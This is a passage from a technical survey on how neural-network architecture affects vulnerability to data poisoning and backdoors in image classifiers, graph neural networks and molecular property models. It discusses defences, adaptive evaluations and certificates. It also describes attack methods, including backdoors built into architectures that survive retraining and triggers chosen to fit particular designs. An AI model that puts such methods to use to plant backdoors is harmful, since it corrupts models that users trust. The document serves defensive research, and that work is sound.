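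Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, also found ViTs more sensitive than convolutional networks to triggers confined to patches, and they too attribute this to self-attention. For evasion attacks, however, *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks. An architecture's robustness to evasion therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to backdoors.

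Attention can also help the defender. In a ViT, standard methods for finding the part of an image that most influenced a prediction usually point to the trigger, even after a hidden-trigger attack. Subramanya and colleagues blacked out that region and ran the network again. On ViT-Base, the attack success rate fell from 61.4% to 16.4% and clean accuracy from 79.0% to 76.9%. On ResNet50, the same procedure missed the trigger. The attack success rate rose slightly, from 34.8% to 37.2%, and clean accuracy fell by ten points. With this defence, ViT was therefore safer than the convolutional network, the opposite of the order in the table. The defender must run the network twice on every image and guess the size of the trigger. Against WaNet, which has no patch to black out, the defence reduced the attack success rate only from 41.8% to 36.0%.

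### State-space models

A more recent family of image networks, the state-space models, goes through the patches one after another and keeps a running summary of them. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th patch and $h_i$ the summary after it,

$$h_i=A_i\,h_{i-1}+B_i\,x_i,$$

where $A_i$ sets how much of the old summary survives and $B_i$ how much of the new patch enters. The network computes both from the image.

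Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, compared Vim, one such network, with ResNet18, the small transformer DeiT, and MambaOut, which resembles Vim without the running summary. They trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, and fine-tuned pretrained ones on ImageNet. Poisoning rates were 5% for WaNet and below 3% for the other attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy without an attack, followed by the average attack success rate.

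| Network | CIFAR-10 (11 attacks) | Traffic signs (10 attacks) | ImageNet (3 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.9 / 91.5 | 97.2 / 80.5 | 69.8 / 91.2 |
| DeiT | 91.0 / 62.3 | 94.1 / 63.4 | 70.1 / 95.7 |
| Vim | 86.2 / 71.1 | 91.3 / 61.5 | 77.3 / 94.5 |
| MambaOut | 83.5 / 43.0 | 89.3 / 47.6 | 78.8 / 69.0 |

On ImageNet the transformer was easier to backdoor than ResNet18, as in the comparison by Subramanya and colleagues, but on the two smaller datasets ResNet18 was by far the most vulnerable network. Results for single attacks vary even more. On CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 99.4% of the time on DeiT and 54.9% on Vim. ISSBA, which gives every image its own invisible trigger, succeeded 1.4% of the time on DeiT and 99.8% on Vim. An average over attacks therefore depends heavily on which attacks it includes.

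Differences in clean accuracy again make the results hard to interpret. On the traffic signs, ranking the networks by attack success gives the same order as ranking them by clean accuracy, so the ones that seem robust may have learned less of everything. That can't explain MambaOut's result on ImageNet, where it had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest attack success rate. But Lee and colleagues fine-tuned MambaOut for ten epochs and Vim for only three, and MambaOut's advantage disappeared when the trigger was changed to faint single pixels repeated across every patch. That attack succeeded 98.3% of the time on MambaOut and 97.9% on Vim.

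Researchers also disagree about what the running summary does. Lee and colleagues argue that it links neighbouring patches and so makes a local trigger easier to learn, while Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, argue that it makes a local trigger fade. If $A_i$ were always 0.9, the trace of a trigger in one patch would shrink to about 0.5% of its original strength after another 50 patches. A weak signal in every patch would instead build up to ten times the strength of a single contribution, because each patch renews it. Wu and Zhang therefore spread a faint pattern over the whole image, at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Their attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on ResNet-18, MambaOut and two state-space models. This is a harder test than poisoned data alone, because the attacker controls the whole training process, but it suggests that any protection the summary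 gives against local triggers does not extend to triggers designed around it.

Lee and colleagues also compared two sizes of Vim on ImageNet and found the larger one less vulnerable. BadNets succeeded 99.2% of the time on the version with 7 million weights and 82.4% on the one with 26 million. For the repeated-pixel trigger, the rates were 97.9% and 70.5%. Manoj and Blum's theory ties vulnerability to spare capacity, which might suggest the opposite result, but it concerns whether a backdoor can exist. A few epochs of fine-tuning may not find every backdoor that a network has room for. Two sizes of a single design are too few to show how size affects vulnerability in general.

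The architecture also affects the traces that a backdoor leaves for a detector to find. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) ranks eight attacks by how visible they are in a network's internal features. The rankings for ResNet18 and VGG16 largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but an individual attack's rank can change with the architecture. Two further measures, which examine the weights, depend on convolutional channels, so they do not work on a transformer.

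Hand-made designs give mixed results, but an automated search could find a better one. Neural architecture search tries many combinations of layers and keeps those that score best on some criterion. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several searches that include robustness to evasion in the criterion. For backdoors, it instead describes hand-designed modules, including a honeypot branch. An attacker could also poison the data used for the search, but Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) had little success when they tried this in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*. The search algorithm withstood their carefully made clean-label poison surprisingly well, and random label flips did more damage.

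### Skip connections

The idea that skip connections help backdoors has some intuitive appeal. A trigger is a simple pattern, and a skip connection offers it a way past layers that might otherwise transform it beyond recognition. Yang and colleagues examined this on ResNet-18 in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* by adding a dial to every skip connection:

$$z_i=f(z_{i-1})+\gamma\,z_{i-1}.$$

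Here $z_i$ is the output of layer $i$, $f$ is its convolutional part, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=1$ the network is an ordinary ResNet, and at $\gamma=0$ the skip connection is removed. Lowering $\gamma$ also weakens the gradient that flows back through the connection during training.

When Yang and colleagues trained networks on poisoned data with a small $\gamma$, the attack success rate and clean accuracy barely changed. When they trained normally and reduced $\gamma$ afterwards, the attack success rate fell. Reducing $\gamma$ in some layers, which they called critical, lowered it much faster than clean accuracy. These layers were similar for BadNets and WaNet and did not necessarily include the first or last layer.

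An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a trained network receives a picture of a frog with the trigger on it. In one layer, the convolutions contribute 2 to the score for "frog" and 1 to the score for "aeroplane", the attacker's target, while the skip connection contributes 1 to frog and 4 to aeroplane. The network predicts aeroplane, by 5 to 3. Scaling the skip connection by $\gamma$ changes the scores to $1+4\gamma$ for aeroplane and $2+\gamma$ for frog, so the network predicts frog when $\gamma$ is below one third. But if $\gamma$ had been low from the start, the poisoned examples would have kept the training error high until the convolutions learned to supply enough evidence for aeroplane by themselves. Reducing $\gamma$ after training works because the weights can no longer adapt.

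In real networks, however, clean predictions also rely on the skip connections. On CIFAR-10, removing the skip connection in the critical layer stopped BadNets completely but left clean accuracy at 14.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned that layer afterwards on clean data equal to 10% of the training set, a method they call shortcut suppression with fine-tuning (SSFT).

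| Treatment of the BadNets model on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.02 | 96.96 |
| Fine-tuning the critical layer only | 91.82 | 96.73 |
| Removing its skip connection only | 14.30 | 0.00 |
| Both (SSFT) | 89.08 | 0.31 |

Neither step works alone, but together they nearly eliminate the backdoor and lower clean accuracy by 2.9 points. The attack success rate fell from 96.8% to 0.4% for WaNet and from 100% to 4.6% for a clean-label attack. To find the critical layer, the defender plants their own backdoor in the suspect model and looks for the layer where reducing $\gamma$ weakens it fastest. This works only if the attacker's backdoor depends on the same layer. An older repair method, neural attention distillation, did about as well on BadNets, with 0.9% attack success and 90.7% clean accuracy, but WaNet still had 11.3% attack success after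 the repair.

These results support repairing models with SSFT more than they support building networks without skip connections. A network trained with weakened skip connections learned the backdoor just as well, and VGG16, which has no skip connections, was no safer on average than the two ResNets in the ImageNet comparison. An attacker who controls training might keep $\gamma$ low to push the backdoor into the convolutions, where SSFT would have less effect on it. None of the four attacks that Yang and colleagues tried was designed to evade SSFT.

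The opposing claim, that residual (skip) connections make a network more vulnerable, comes with *BadRes*, an attack built around them. An attack that exploits a component shows that the component can carry a backdoor, but not that it raises the overall risk. Showing that would require removing the component, retraining on the same poisoned data and finding the backdoor harder to learn. Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ResNet-18 and saw almost no difference.

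### Structure effects in federated learning

Some newer evidence favours the claim. In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated federated learning with 100 users, some of them malicious. The trigger was a fractal pattern, which repeats itself at several scales and so spreads over many spatial frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with 5% poisoned data on ResNet-18 and on DenseNet-121, where each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. ViT-Base needed about 12% poisoned data to reach the same success rate, and VGG-16 also needed considerably more than the ResNet. Results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet followed the same trend. Wang and colleagues conclude that skip and dense connections preserve the trigger as it passes through the network.

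For ViT, this result is the opposite of what Subramanya and colleagues found. The two experiments have little in common. In one, a user retrains the last layer of a published network, while in the other, many users train a shared model over many rounds. Wang and colleagues also chose fractal patterns as the trigger because they expected them to suit networks with many parallel paths, so a ranking based on this trigger partly reflects how well it suits each network.

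Wang and colleagues measure this fit as the network's response to the fractal trigger divided by its response to an ordinary fixed one. Across architectures on CIFAR-10, the ratio correlates strongly with the attack success rate (0.91), but the figure comes from only a handful of designs. The attacker also uses the ratio to choose which users to corrupt. Without that selection, attack success on ResNet-18 fell from 89.2% to 68.3%, so a good part of the attack's strength comes from the choice of users. A more basic problem is that the paper's conclusion describes a different attack, with another name, kind of trigger and set of results. Until someone repeats the experiments, they are weak evidence that skip connections generally make backdoors easier to learn.

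On this account, reducing the number of parallel paths or adding noise during training should defend against backdoors. Noise from differential privacy cut the attack success rate on ResNet-18 from 89.2% to 37.8% at the highest level tested. Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of fewer paths by removing connections from one network and keeping the rest of it unchanged, which would have been the natural counterpart to Yang and colleagues' experiment.

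### Backdoors in the architecture itself

An attacker who supplies the network definition, the code that lists the layers and their connections, can build a backdoor into the architecture itself. The attacker adds a pathway that disrupts the output when the trigger is present. This pathway does not depend on learned weights, and it contributes almost nothing on clean inputs, so training is unlikely to counteract it. A user can discard every weight the attacker supplied, train on clean data and still end up with a backdoored model.

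In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks, by poisoning the data, by editing the weights and by changing the architecture. They then simulated a user who reset all the weights and trained the networks on celebrity faces. After this retraining, the trigger had no more effect on the first two networks than on an unattacked one. In the network with the architectural backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing, and in one demonstration the network identified four different people as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor also modestly reduced accuracy on images without the trigger.

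The architectural backdoor also survived when the user fine-tuned a classifier for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, whereas the model with edited weights lost its backdoor within one epoch and the poisoned model lost its backdoor gradually. *BadScan* (2024) extends the attack to state-space models and reports that it survives retraining there too.

Users therefore need an architecture they can trust. Retraining from scratch is the most thorough repair for a poisoned model, but it removes only what is in the weights. It is unclear how often backdoored architectures circulate. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a scan of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The flagged files include one with a subgraph resembling an architectural backdoor, but a flag does not confirm an attack.

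Bober-Irizar and colleagues propose several checks for architectural backdoors. A backdoor that survives retraining needs a fairly direct route from the input to the output, because retraining changes the intermediate layers unpredictably. A reviewer can trace the connections and reject a design that has such a route. The reviewer can also look for unusual components, by eye or with interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each part of a network can produce. Parts whose output always stays within the same constant bounds are suspicious. An ordinary output layer treats all classes alike, so an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, rather than any wrong answer, has to make that layer irregular, which is easier to see.

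These checks suit networks that people have designed and can read. Automated search produces irregular architectures in which an extra connection would be hard to notice, and both Bober-Irizar and colleagues and the 2025 survey consider such architectures a likely place to hide a backdoor. However, when Bober-Irizar and colleagues used a search algorithm to generate backdoored designs, the trigger's effect was too weak to change many predictions, and fine-tuning removed it within a few epochs. They suspect that the algorithm had too limited a set of components to choose from, and that a broader search might succeed.

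## Which graph neural network designs resist poisoned graphs, and do they survive adaptive attacks?

*Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces the damage from false edges in a GNN to the aggregation rule, which treats a false neighbour like a true one. Suppose a node averages a feature over four neighbours with the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and gets 1.0. If the attacker adds an edge to a node with the value 11.0, the average rises to 3.0, an error of 2.0. In the next layer, any original neighbour that averages five values including this one is off by a fifth of that error, or 0.4, although the attacker never changed its edges.

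A network that ignores edges is immune to false ones, but it has much lower clean accuracy because real edges carry a lot of information. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, but as Tang and colleagues point out, ordinary training doesn't teach it which edges are false. Their network, PA-GNN, first trains on clean graphs from a similar field, to which the defender has added false edges, and learns to give those edges low weights. It then adapts to the poisoned graph. This requires trusted clean graphs, so it is partly an added defence.

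### Robust aggregation

A designer can replace the mean with the median. For the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 11.0, the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the false neighbour's value were 11 million. The attacker needs as many false neighbours as honest ones to push the median outside the range of the honest values. With four false neighbours at 11.0, the two middle values are 1.1 and 11.0, and the median rises to 6.05.

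Median aggregation gives little protection to a node with only one honest neighbour. If that neighbour has the value 1.0 and a false one has 11.0, the median and the mean are both 6.0. Many GNNs also include the node's own value. If that is 1.0 too, the median returns to 1.0, but a second false neighbour with the value 11.0 raises it to 6.0 again. This matters in sparse graphs, where many nodes have only one or two neighbours. If we count only one end of each edge and ignore the nodes' own values, an attacker with 100 false edges could match the number of honest neighbours of 25 nodes that have four each, or of 100 nodes that have one each. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of changes needed to attack a single node was usually proportional to its number of neighbours.

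The median also discards legitimate information. If two of five neighbouring papers contain a word, the mean of that word's feature is 0.4, but the median is 0. Most words are absent from most papers, so the median of the raw word features would be 0 almost everywhere. A network that uses the median is also awkward to train, because only the middle values affect the result.

Softer versions reduce both problems. The medoid of a set of vectors is the one with the smallest total distance to the others. The soft medoid is a weighted average of all the vectors, in which the weight falls as this total distance grows:

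$$\sum_i s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\|x_i-x_j\|\right)}{\sum_k\exp\left(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\|x_k-x_j\|\right)}.$$

In the example, the total distances are 10.5, 10.2, 10.2 and 10.3 for the honest values and 40.0 for the false one. The result is 1.00 with $T=1$, 1.13 with $T=10$, and 2.57 with $T=100$, which is most of the way back to the mean. A higher $T$ therefore keeps more information from every neighbour, including false ones. The soft median similarly relaxes the median so that training can adjust the network through all the values.

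### Weighting edges by similarity

GNNGuard weights edges by similarity in every layer. It calculates the cosine similarity of two connected nodes' current vectors, smooths it over successive layers and uses it to filter the messages between them. For example, if a paper and its genuine neighbour each contain three of the listed words and share two, their cosine similarity is 2/3. For a false neighbour with three entirely different words, it is 0.

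GNNGuard can protect a node with a single honest neighbour because it compares each neighbour with the node itself and does not depend on a majority. But a false neighbour that shares one of the three words has a similarity of 1/3. If two honest neighbours have the value 1.0 and this one has 11.0, weighting by similarity lowers the average only from 4.3 to 3.0. A cut-off at 0.5 would remove the false neighbour, but also every honest citation between papers with different vocabularies.

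An older method, Jaccard-GCN, makes a similar comparison once, before training, and deletes the edges between dissimilar nodes. It then trains an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN), the usual baseline, on the filtered graph. A GCN averages neighbours with weights that depend on how many edges each node has. Both methods rely on the attacker connecting dissimilar nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that designers often derive such rules from the edges that a single known attack produces, and that an attacker who knows the rule can use only edges that satisfy it.

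### Energy-conserving graph flows

A different approach treats a GNN's layers as steps in time. In one family of designs, features spread along the edges as heat spreads through metal. Some of these networks have Lyapunov stability, meaning that a system that starts close enough to an equilibrium stays close to it. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that this is not enough to make a network robust. In their example, a system has two features that shrink towards zero, one at rate 1 and the other at rate 5. If it starts at $(0,1)$, it reaches $(0,\,0.000045)$ after two units of time. If an attacker moves the starting point to $(0.05,1)$, it reaches $(0.0068,\,0.000045)$ instead. Both end points are close to zero, as stability requires, but the attacker's contribution is now about 150 times as large as the original signal. A linear classifier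 can easily put the two end points in different classes.

Their alternative, HANG, borrows its equations from Hamiltonian mechanics. Each node has a feature vector $q$ and a second vector $p$, which plays the part of momentum. A small GCN computes an energy $H$ for the whole graph from all these vectors, and the vectors evolve according to

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

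The energy then stays constant, because the two contributions to its change cancel:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=0.$$

For the energy $H=(q^2+p^2)/2$ with one feature, the point $(q,p)$ moves in a circle around the origin. Two points that start 0.05 apart stay 0.05 apart, whereas heat flow would gradually merge them with each other and with nodes of other classes. At the end, HANG classifies each node from $q$ alone.

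A learned energy does not generally preserve distances like this. More importantly, $H$ depends on the graph, so a false edge changes the energy function. The network then conserves the energy of the poisoned graph, but this does not limit how far the predictions move. The case for HANG therefore rests on experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested it alongside HANG-quad, a variant that restricts the form of the energy to add Lyapunov stability.

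The poisoning tests used graphs in which the Metattack attack had changed up to 25% of the edges before training. Polblogs is a network of political blogs, and Pubmed is a citation network of medical papers. SVD-GCN and ProGNN are defences that try to repair the graph. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and the headings show the share of edges changed.

| Network | Polblogs, 0% | Polblogs, 5% | Polblogs, 25% | Pubmed, 0% | Pubmed, 25% |
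|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.7 | 73.1 | 49.2 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| SVD-GCN | 95.3 | 89.1 | 48.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| ProGNN | 93.2 | 93.3 | 63.2 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| HANG | 94.8 | 80.2 | 65.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| HANG-quad | 94.6 | 94.4 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 85.0 |

On Polblogs, HANG-quad did far better than the others at the highest attack rate, although its results varied by almost nine points between runs. Plain HANG was less accurate than ProGNN at 5%, so energy conservation alone does not explain the advantage. On Pubmed, neither version lost noticeable accuracy to the attack, but ProGNN was more accurate than both at every rate. On the clean graph, both versions were about two points less accurate than the GCN.

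The results are much more striking for test-time attacks, in which the attacker adds new nodes after the model has been trained on a clean graph, but they are not evidence that a design resists poisoned training data. On Cora, a citation network, three such attacks reduced the GCN's accuracy from 88.3% to between 33% and 36%. HANG fell from 87.1% to between 77% and 80%. HANG-quad stayed above 78%, but its accuracy on clean data was only 79.7%, 8.6 points below the GCN's.

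In both sets of results, the attacker prepared the changes without using HANG, usually on a substitute model. Zhao and colleagues also ran supplementary test-time attacks with full access to the model, but the poisoning comparison includes no adaptive attack.

### An adaptive evaluation of seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues examined how much this omission matters. They sorted 49 published GNN defences into categories and chose seven before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited in each category. They then designed an attack against each one, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model, its data and the defence. The table groups the defences by where they act.

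| What the defence changes | Published defences | Tested | Clearest advantage left over a GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph | 11 | Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN | None |
| The training | 20 | GRAND | GRAND, in some settings |
| The architecture | 18 | GNNGuard, RGCN, soft median | Soft median, in some settings |

SVD-GCN replaces the table of connections with an approximation that keeps only its broad patterns. ProGNN learns a corrected graph together with the model. GRAND randomly blanks out features in several copies of the data and trains the network to give the same answer for each copy. RGCN represents each node by a bell-shaped distribution and gives less weight to features with high variance. The evaluation left out the half of the 20 training defences that use robust training, such as adversarial training.

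Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the defences on two citation graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer, using both poisoning and test-time attacks. Attacks on the whole test set could change up to 15% of the edges, while attacks on a single node could make up to twice as many changes as the node had neighbours. For comparison, they also used non-adaptive attacks, which were designed against an ordinary GCN and then applied to each defence.

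They plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges and used the area under the curve to measure robustness. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, because below that level the user would get better accuracy by discarding the graph. The adaptive attacks reduced robustness by 40% on average compared with the non-adaptive ones, and the reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

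Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML dropped below 24% when the attacker changed only 2% of the edges. In the Polblogs comparison above, it kept 89.1% accuracy with 5% of the edges changed, 16 points more than the GCN. The datasets differ, but the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on any result from ready-made poisoned graphs, including HANG's.

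GRAND and the soft median kept some of their advantage, though less than their designers had reported. (Mujkanovic and colleagues write "Soft-Medoid" when reporting this, evidently a slip for the soft median they tested.) GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. The soft median's result is the best evidence here for robust aggregation, but the tested version also filtered edges during preprocessing, so aggregation may not explain the whole result.

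The comparison was fair to the defences. Many did poorly with their designers' settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned them to be more robust at the same clean accuracy. They tuned the baseline GCN in the same way. Earlier papers may have exaggerated their gains partly because they compared a tuned defence with an untuned baseline.

The designs also had different weak points. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median. This makes sense for GNNGuard and the soft median, because giving less weight to suspicious neighbours cannot restore missing ones. The result also qualifies Tang and colleagues' view that adding edges is more effective than deleting them.

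Real attackers rarely know a model this well, so some of the defences may still help against a less informed one. But secrecy offers limited protection. Graph changes designed against one defence, especially ProGNN, often damaged others too, although the attack made for a particular defence did the most damage in 15 of 16 comparisons. Finding the first successful attack took only about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Where these attacks failed, a better one might still succeed, and only a certificate could rule that out.

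On Cora ML, the designs with higher clean accuracy also tended to withstand the adaptive attacks better. Running time was more of a problem than clean accuracy. Most of the experiments took a few hours, but those with ProGNN and GRAND probably needed several days on a graphics card, and few of the defences could handle graphs much larger than the two tested. HANG did run on a citation graph of about 170,000 papers, on which a related flow network ran out of memory. However, it has to calculate the gradient of the energy at every time step, so each prediction takes more computation than with a GCN.

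### Backdoors in molecular graphs

The attacks so far aimed to make predictions wrong. For backdoors, *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five GNN architectures that predict the properties of molecules. Atoms are the nodes, chemical bonds are the edges, and the trigger is a small group of atoms attached to the molecule. Many published attacks produce impossible molecules that ordinary chemistry software would reject. Nguyen and colleagues put a validity check in front of the model, both in training and in use, and counted rejected molecules as failed attacks. Their attack, ChemBack, uses only valid molecules that resemble the target class.

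The four tasks are to predict whether a compound can enter the brain (BBBP), whether it blocks an enzyme (BACE), what side effects it has (SIDER) and whether it is toxic (Tox21). The table gives attack success rates in per cent at a poisoning rate of 10%. The last column is the average for four older attacks over all four tasks.

| Network | How it combines neighbours | BBBP | BACE | SIDER | Tox21 | Older attacks |
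|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Weighted average | 69.4 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 81.8 | 34.8 |
| GIN | Sum | 81.9 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 91.4 | 68.0 |
| GraphSAGE | Aggregate kept apart from the node's own features | 86.4 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 70.3 |
| GAT | Attention | 87.3 | 97.9 | 94.3 | 95.6 | 68.7 |
| MPNN | Learned messages that can use bond types | 84.9 | 96.2 | 93.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 |

None of the five networks resists ChemBack. GCN has the lowest attack success rate on BBBP and Tox21 but the highest on BACE and SIDER, and some results vary by as much as 14 points between runs. Attention makes little difference here, as GAT and GraphSAGE are within half a point of each other on average across the tasks. In image networks, attention appeared to make some backdoors easier to learn. The attack reduced GCN's clean accuracy on BBBP by about five points, which a careful user might notice, but reduced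 the other networks' accuracy by less than one point.

GCN's large apparent advantage against the older attacks in the last column may come from how the experiment was run, because the figures look inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an attack cannot succeed more often than its triggered molecules pass the validity check, and this check does not depend on the network. On Tox21, only 24% of the poisoned training molecules from an attack called UGBA passed. GCN's attack success rate of 22.8% is compatible with that, but GIN's rate of 95.6% would require the test molecules to pass about four times as often as the training ones.

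Nguyen and colleagues also tested GNNGuard, this time without the validity check. Averaged over the four tasks, it reduced the success rate of GTA, an early subgraph attack, from 57.6% to 36.4%, and that of an attack based on recurring molecular fragments from 83.6% to 63.2%. As one would expect of a similarity rule, it barely affected the attacks designed to make poisoned examples look ordinary. UGBA's success rate fell from 77.8% to 74.6%, and ChemBack's from 87.3% to 85.1%. GNNGuard lowered clean accuracy by at most about half a point under ChemBack. RGCN did no better, lowering ChemBack's success rate by only about two points on BBBP and SIDER.

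Graph transformers use attention more extensively than GAT does. One of them, GROVER, is pretrained on many unlabelled molecules before the user fine-tunes it. In the same study, its clean accuracy was higher than the GCN's, by 11 points on BBBP under ChemBack, but the attack still succeeded between 79% and 99% of the time, so pretraining on clean molecules did not prevent the backdoor. The results for the older attacks on GROVER are harder to trust. On BBBP and BACE, all eight success rates with the validity check are within a tenth of a point of the GCN's, even though some vary by eight points or more between runs. Two such different networks are very unlikely to agree this closely by chance.

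### Initialisation and length of training

Two networks with the same architecture can also differ in robustness. Before training, a network's weights have random values, and Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, show that the choice of these values matters. For a GCN with $K$ layers and an attacker who changes node features by at most $\epsilon$, they prove that the expected change in the output is no larger than

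$$\gamma=\epsilon\,c\prod_{i=1}^{K}2^{t}\left(\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2\|W_*^{(i)}\|\right).$$

Here $W_0^{(i)}$ are the initial weights of layer $i$, $W_*^{(i)}$ the weights that training converges to, $t$ the number of passes over the training data, and $c$ a constant that depends on the graph. If all weight matrices have size 1, each bracket is 3 and the product for two layers is 9, leaving out the powers of two. Doubling the size of the initial weights raises the product to 16, an increase of 78%.

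The formula is useless as an estimate, because $2^t$ exceeds $10^{30}$ after 100 passes. Ennadir and colleagues give a tighter version that grows much more slowly when the learning rate is small. In either version, a higher limit on the damage does not prove that more damage occurs. Their experiments are more convincing. Ennadir and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and Citeseer and let the attacker change between 10% and 40% of the edges. Attacks succeeded more often when the initial weights were more widely spread, with differences of 5 to 15 points when the attacker could change more edges. For an ordinary network on handwritten digits, the best and worst initialisations differed by about 60 points under attack, although their clean accuracy was similar.

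As training continued, clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked earlier and then declined. Stopping near that peak improves robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but the user needs a realistic attack to find the peak. The theory covers changes to the input of a trained network, not training on a poisoned graph, although one of the two attacks in these experiments was Metattack, which researchers normally use for poisoning.

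Differences of 5 to 15 points are as large as many of the gaps between architectures. On Polblogs with 5% of the edges changed, for example, HANG was seven points ahead of the GCN, and a different initialisation might account for that lead. It would be less likely to explain HANG-quad's 21-point lead. Repeating an experiment with several random seeds does not show whether initialisation explains a gap, because each seed draws initial weights from the same distribution.

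## What has been proved about how architecture affects worst-case poisoning?

An experiment's ranking of GNN designs on a poisoned graph could change under a stronger attack or with different initial weights. A certificate covers every attack within its budget, and the certificates in this section also average over the random initial weights. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) derives them for flipped labels, and *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) derives them for altered node features.

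Certificates allow a fair comparison of architectures only if they are exact. An exact certificate determines, for every test node, whether any permitted attack can change its prediction. An incomplete certificate can miss nodes that are safe. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions are safe in each of two networks, and an incomplete certificate certifies 55 of them in the first network but only 30 in the second because its mathematics suits the first better. The first network then looks almost twice as robust, although both are equally robust. Earlier poisoning certificates that could be applied to neural networks were all incomplete, and they covered smoothed classifiers, ensembles such as partition voting, or models trained with differential privacy. They were therefore of little use for isolating the effect of a particular layer or activation function.

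### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Take a graph in which $m$ nodes have labels $y_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker may flip a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. Let $\mathcal A(y)$ be the set of all label vectors $\tilde y$ that differ from $y$ in at most $\lfloor\epsilon m\rfloor$ places. A network trained on the clean labels gives test node $t$ the score $\hat p_t$, whose sign is the predicted class, and a network trained on $\tilde y$ gives it the score $p_t(\tilde y)$. The attacker's best result against node $t$ is

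$$\min_{\tilde y\in\mathcal A(y)}\ \mathrm{sign}(\hat p_t)\;p_t(\tilde y).$$

If this minimum is above zero, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction. Computing $p_t(\tilde y)$ requires training a network, which is itself a minimisation. The attacker's problem therefore has one optimisation inside another, and such two-level problems are hard to solve.

### From a wide network to a support vector machine

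Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the inner training run with something simpler by assuming that the network is very wide. The tool for this is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly training on one node affects the output for another:

$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb E_\theta\left[\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(i),\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(j)\rangle\right].$$

Here $f_\theta(i)$ is the network's output for node $i$, $\theta$ is the set of all its weights, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(i)$ measures how the output changes with a small change in each weight. $\mathbb E_\theta$ is the average over the random initial weights. If nodes $i$ and $j$ have similar gradients, $Q_{ij}$ is large, and a training step that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. For a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$, the gradient is $x$, so $Q_{ij}$ is the dot product of the two nodes'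 feature vectors.

In an ordinary network, the gradients change as the weights change. In a very wide one, each weight barely moves during training, so $Q$ stays almost constant, and at infinite width it is exactly constant. The table of numbers $Q$ then contains everything about the architecture that matters for training. SGC, for example, is a GCN without the non-linear function between layers. With one hidden layer, its kernel is

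$$Q=2\,S^2XX^\top(S^\top)^2,$$

where $X$ holds the node features and $S$ the weights with which each node averages its neighbours. SGC averages the features twice and then compares nodes by their dot products.

Sabanayagam and colleagues train the network with the loss from the one-poison result of Peinemann and colleagues. At infinite width, this produces a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that scores a new input by its similarity to the training examples:

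$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ lie between 0 and a constant $C$, and training chooses them to minimise

$$-\sum_i\alpha_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}y_iy_j\alpha_i\alpha_jQ_{ij}.$$

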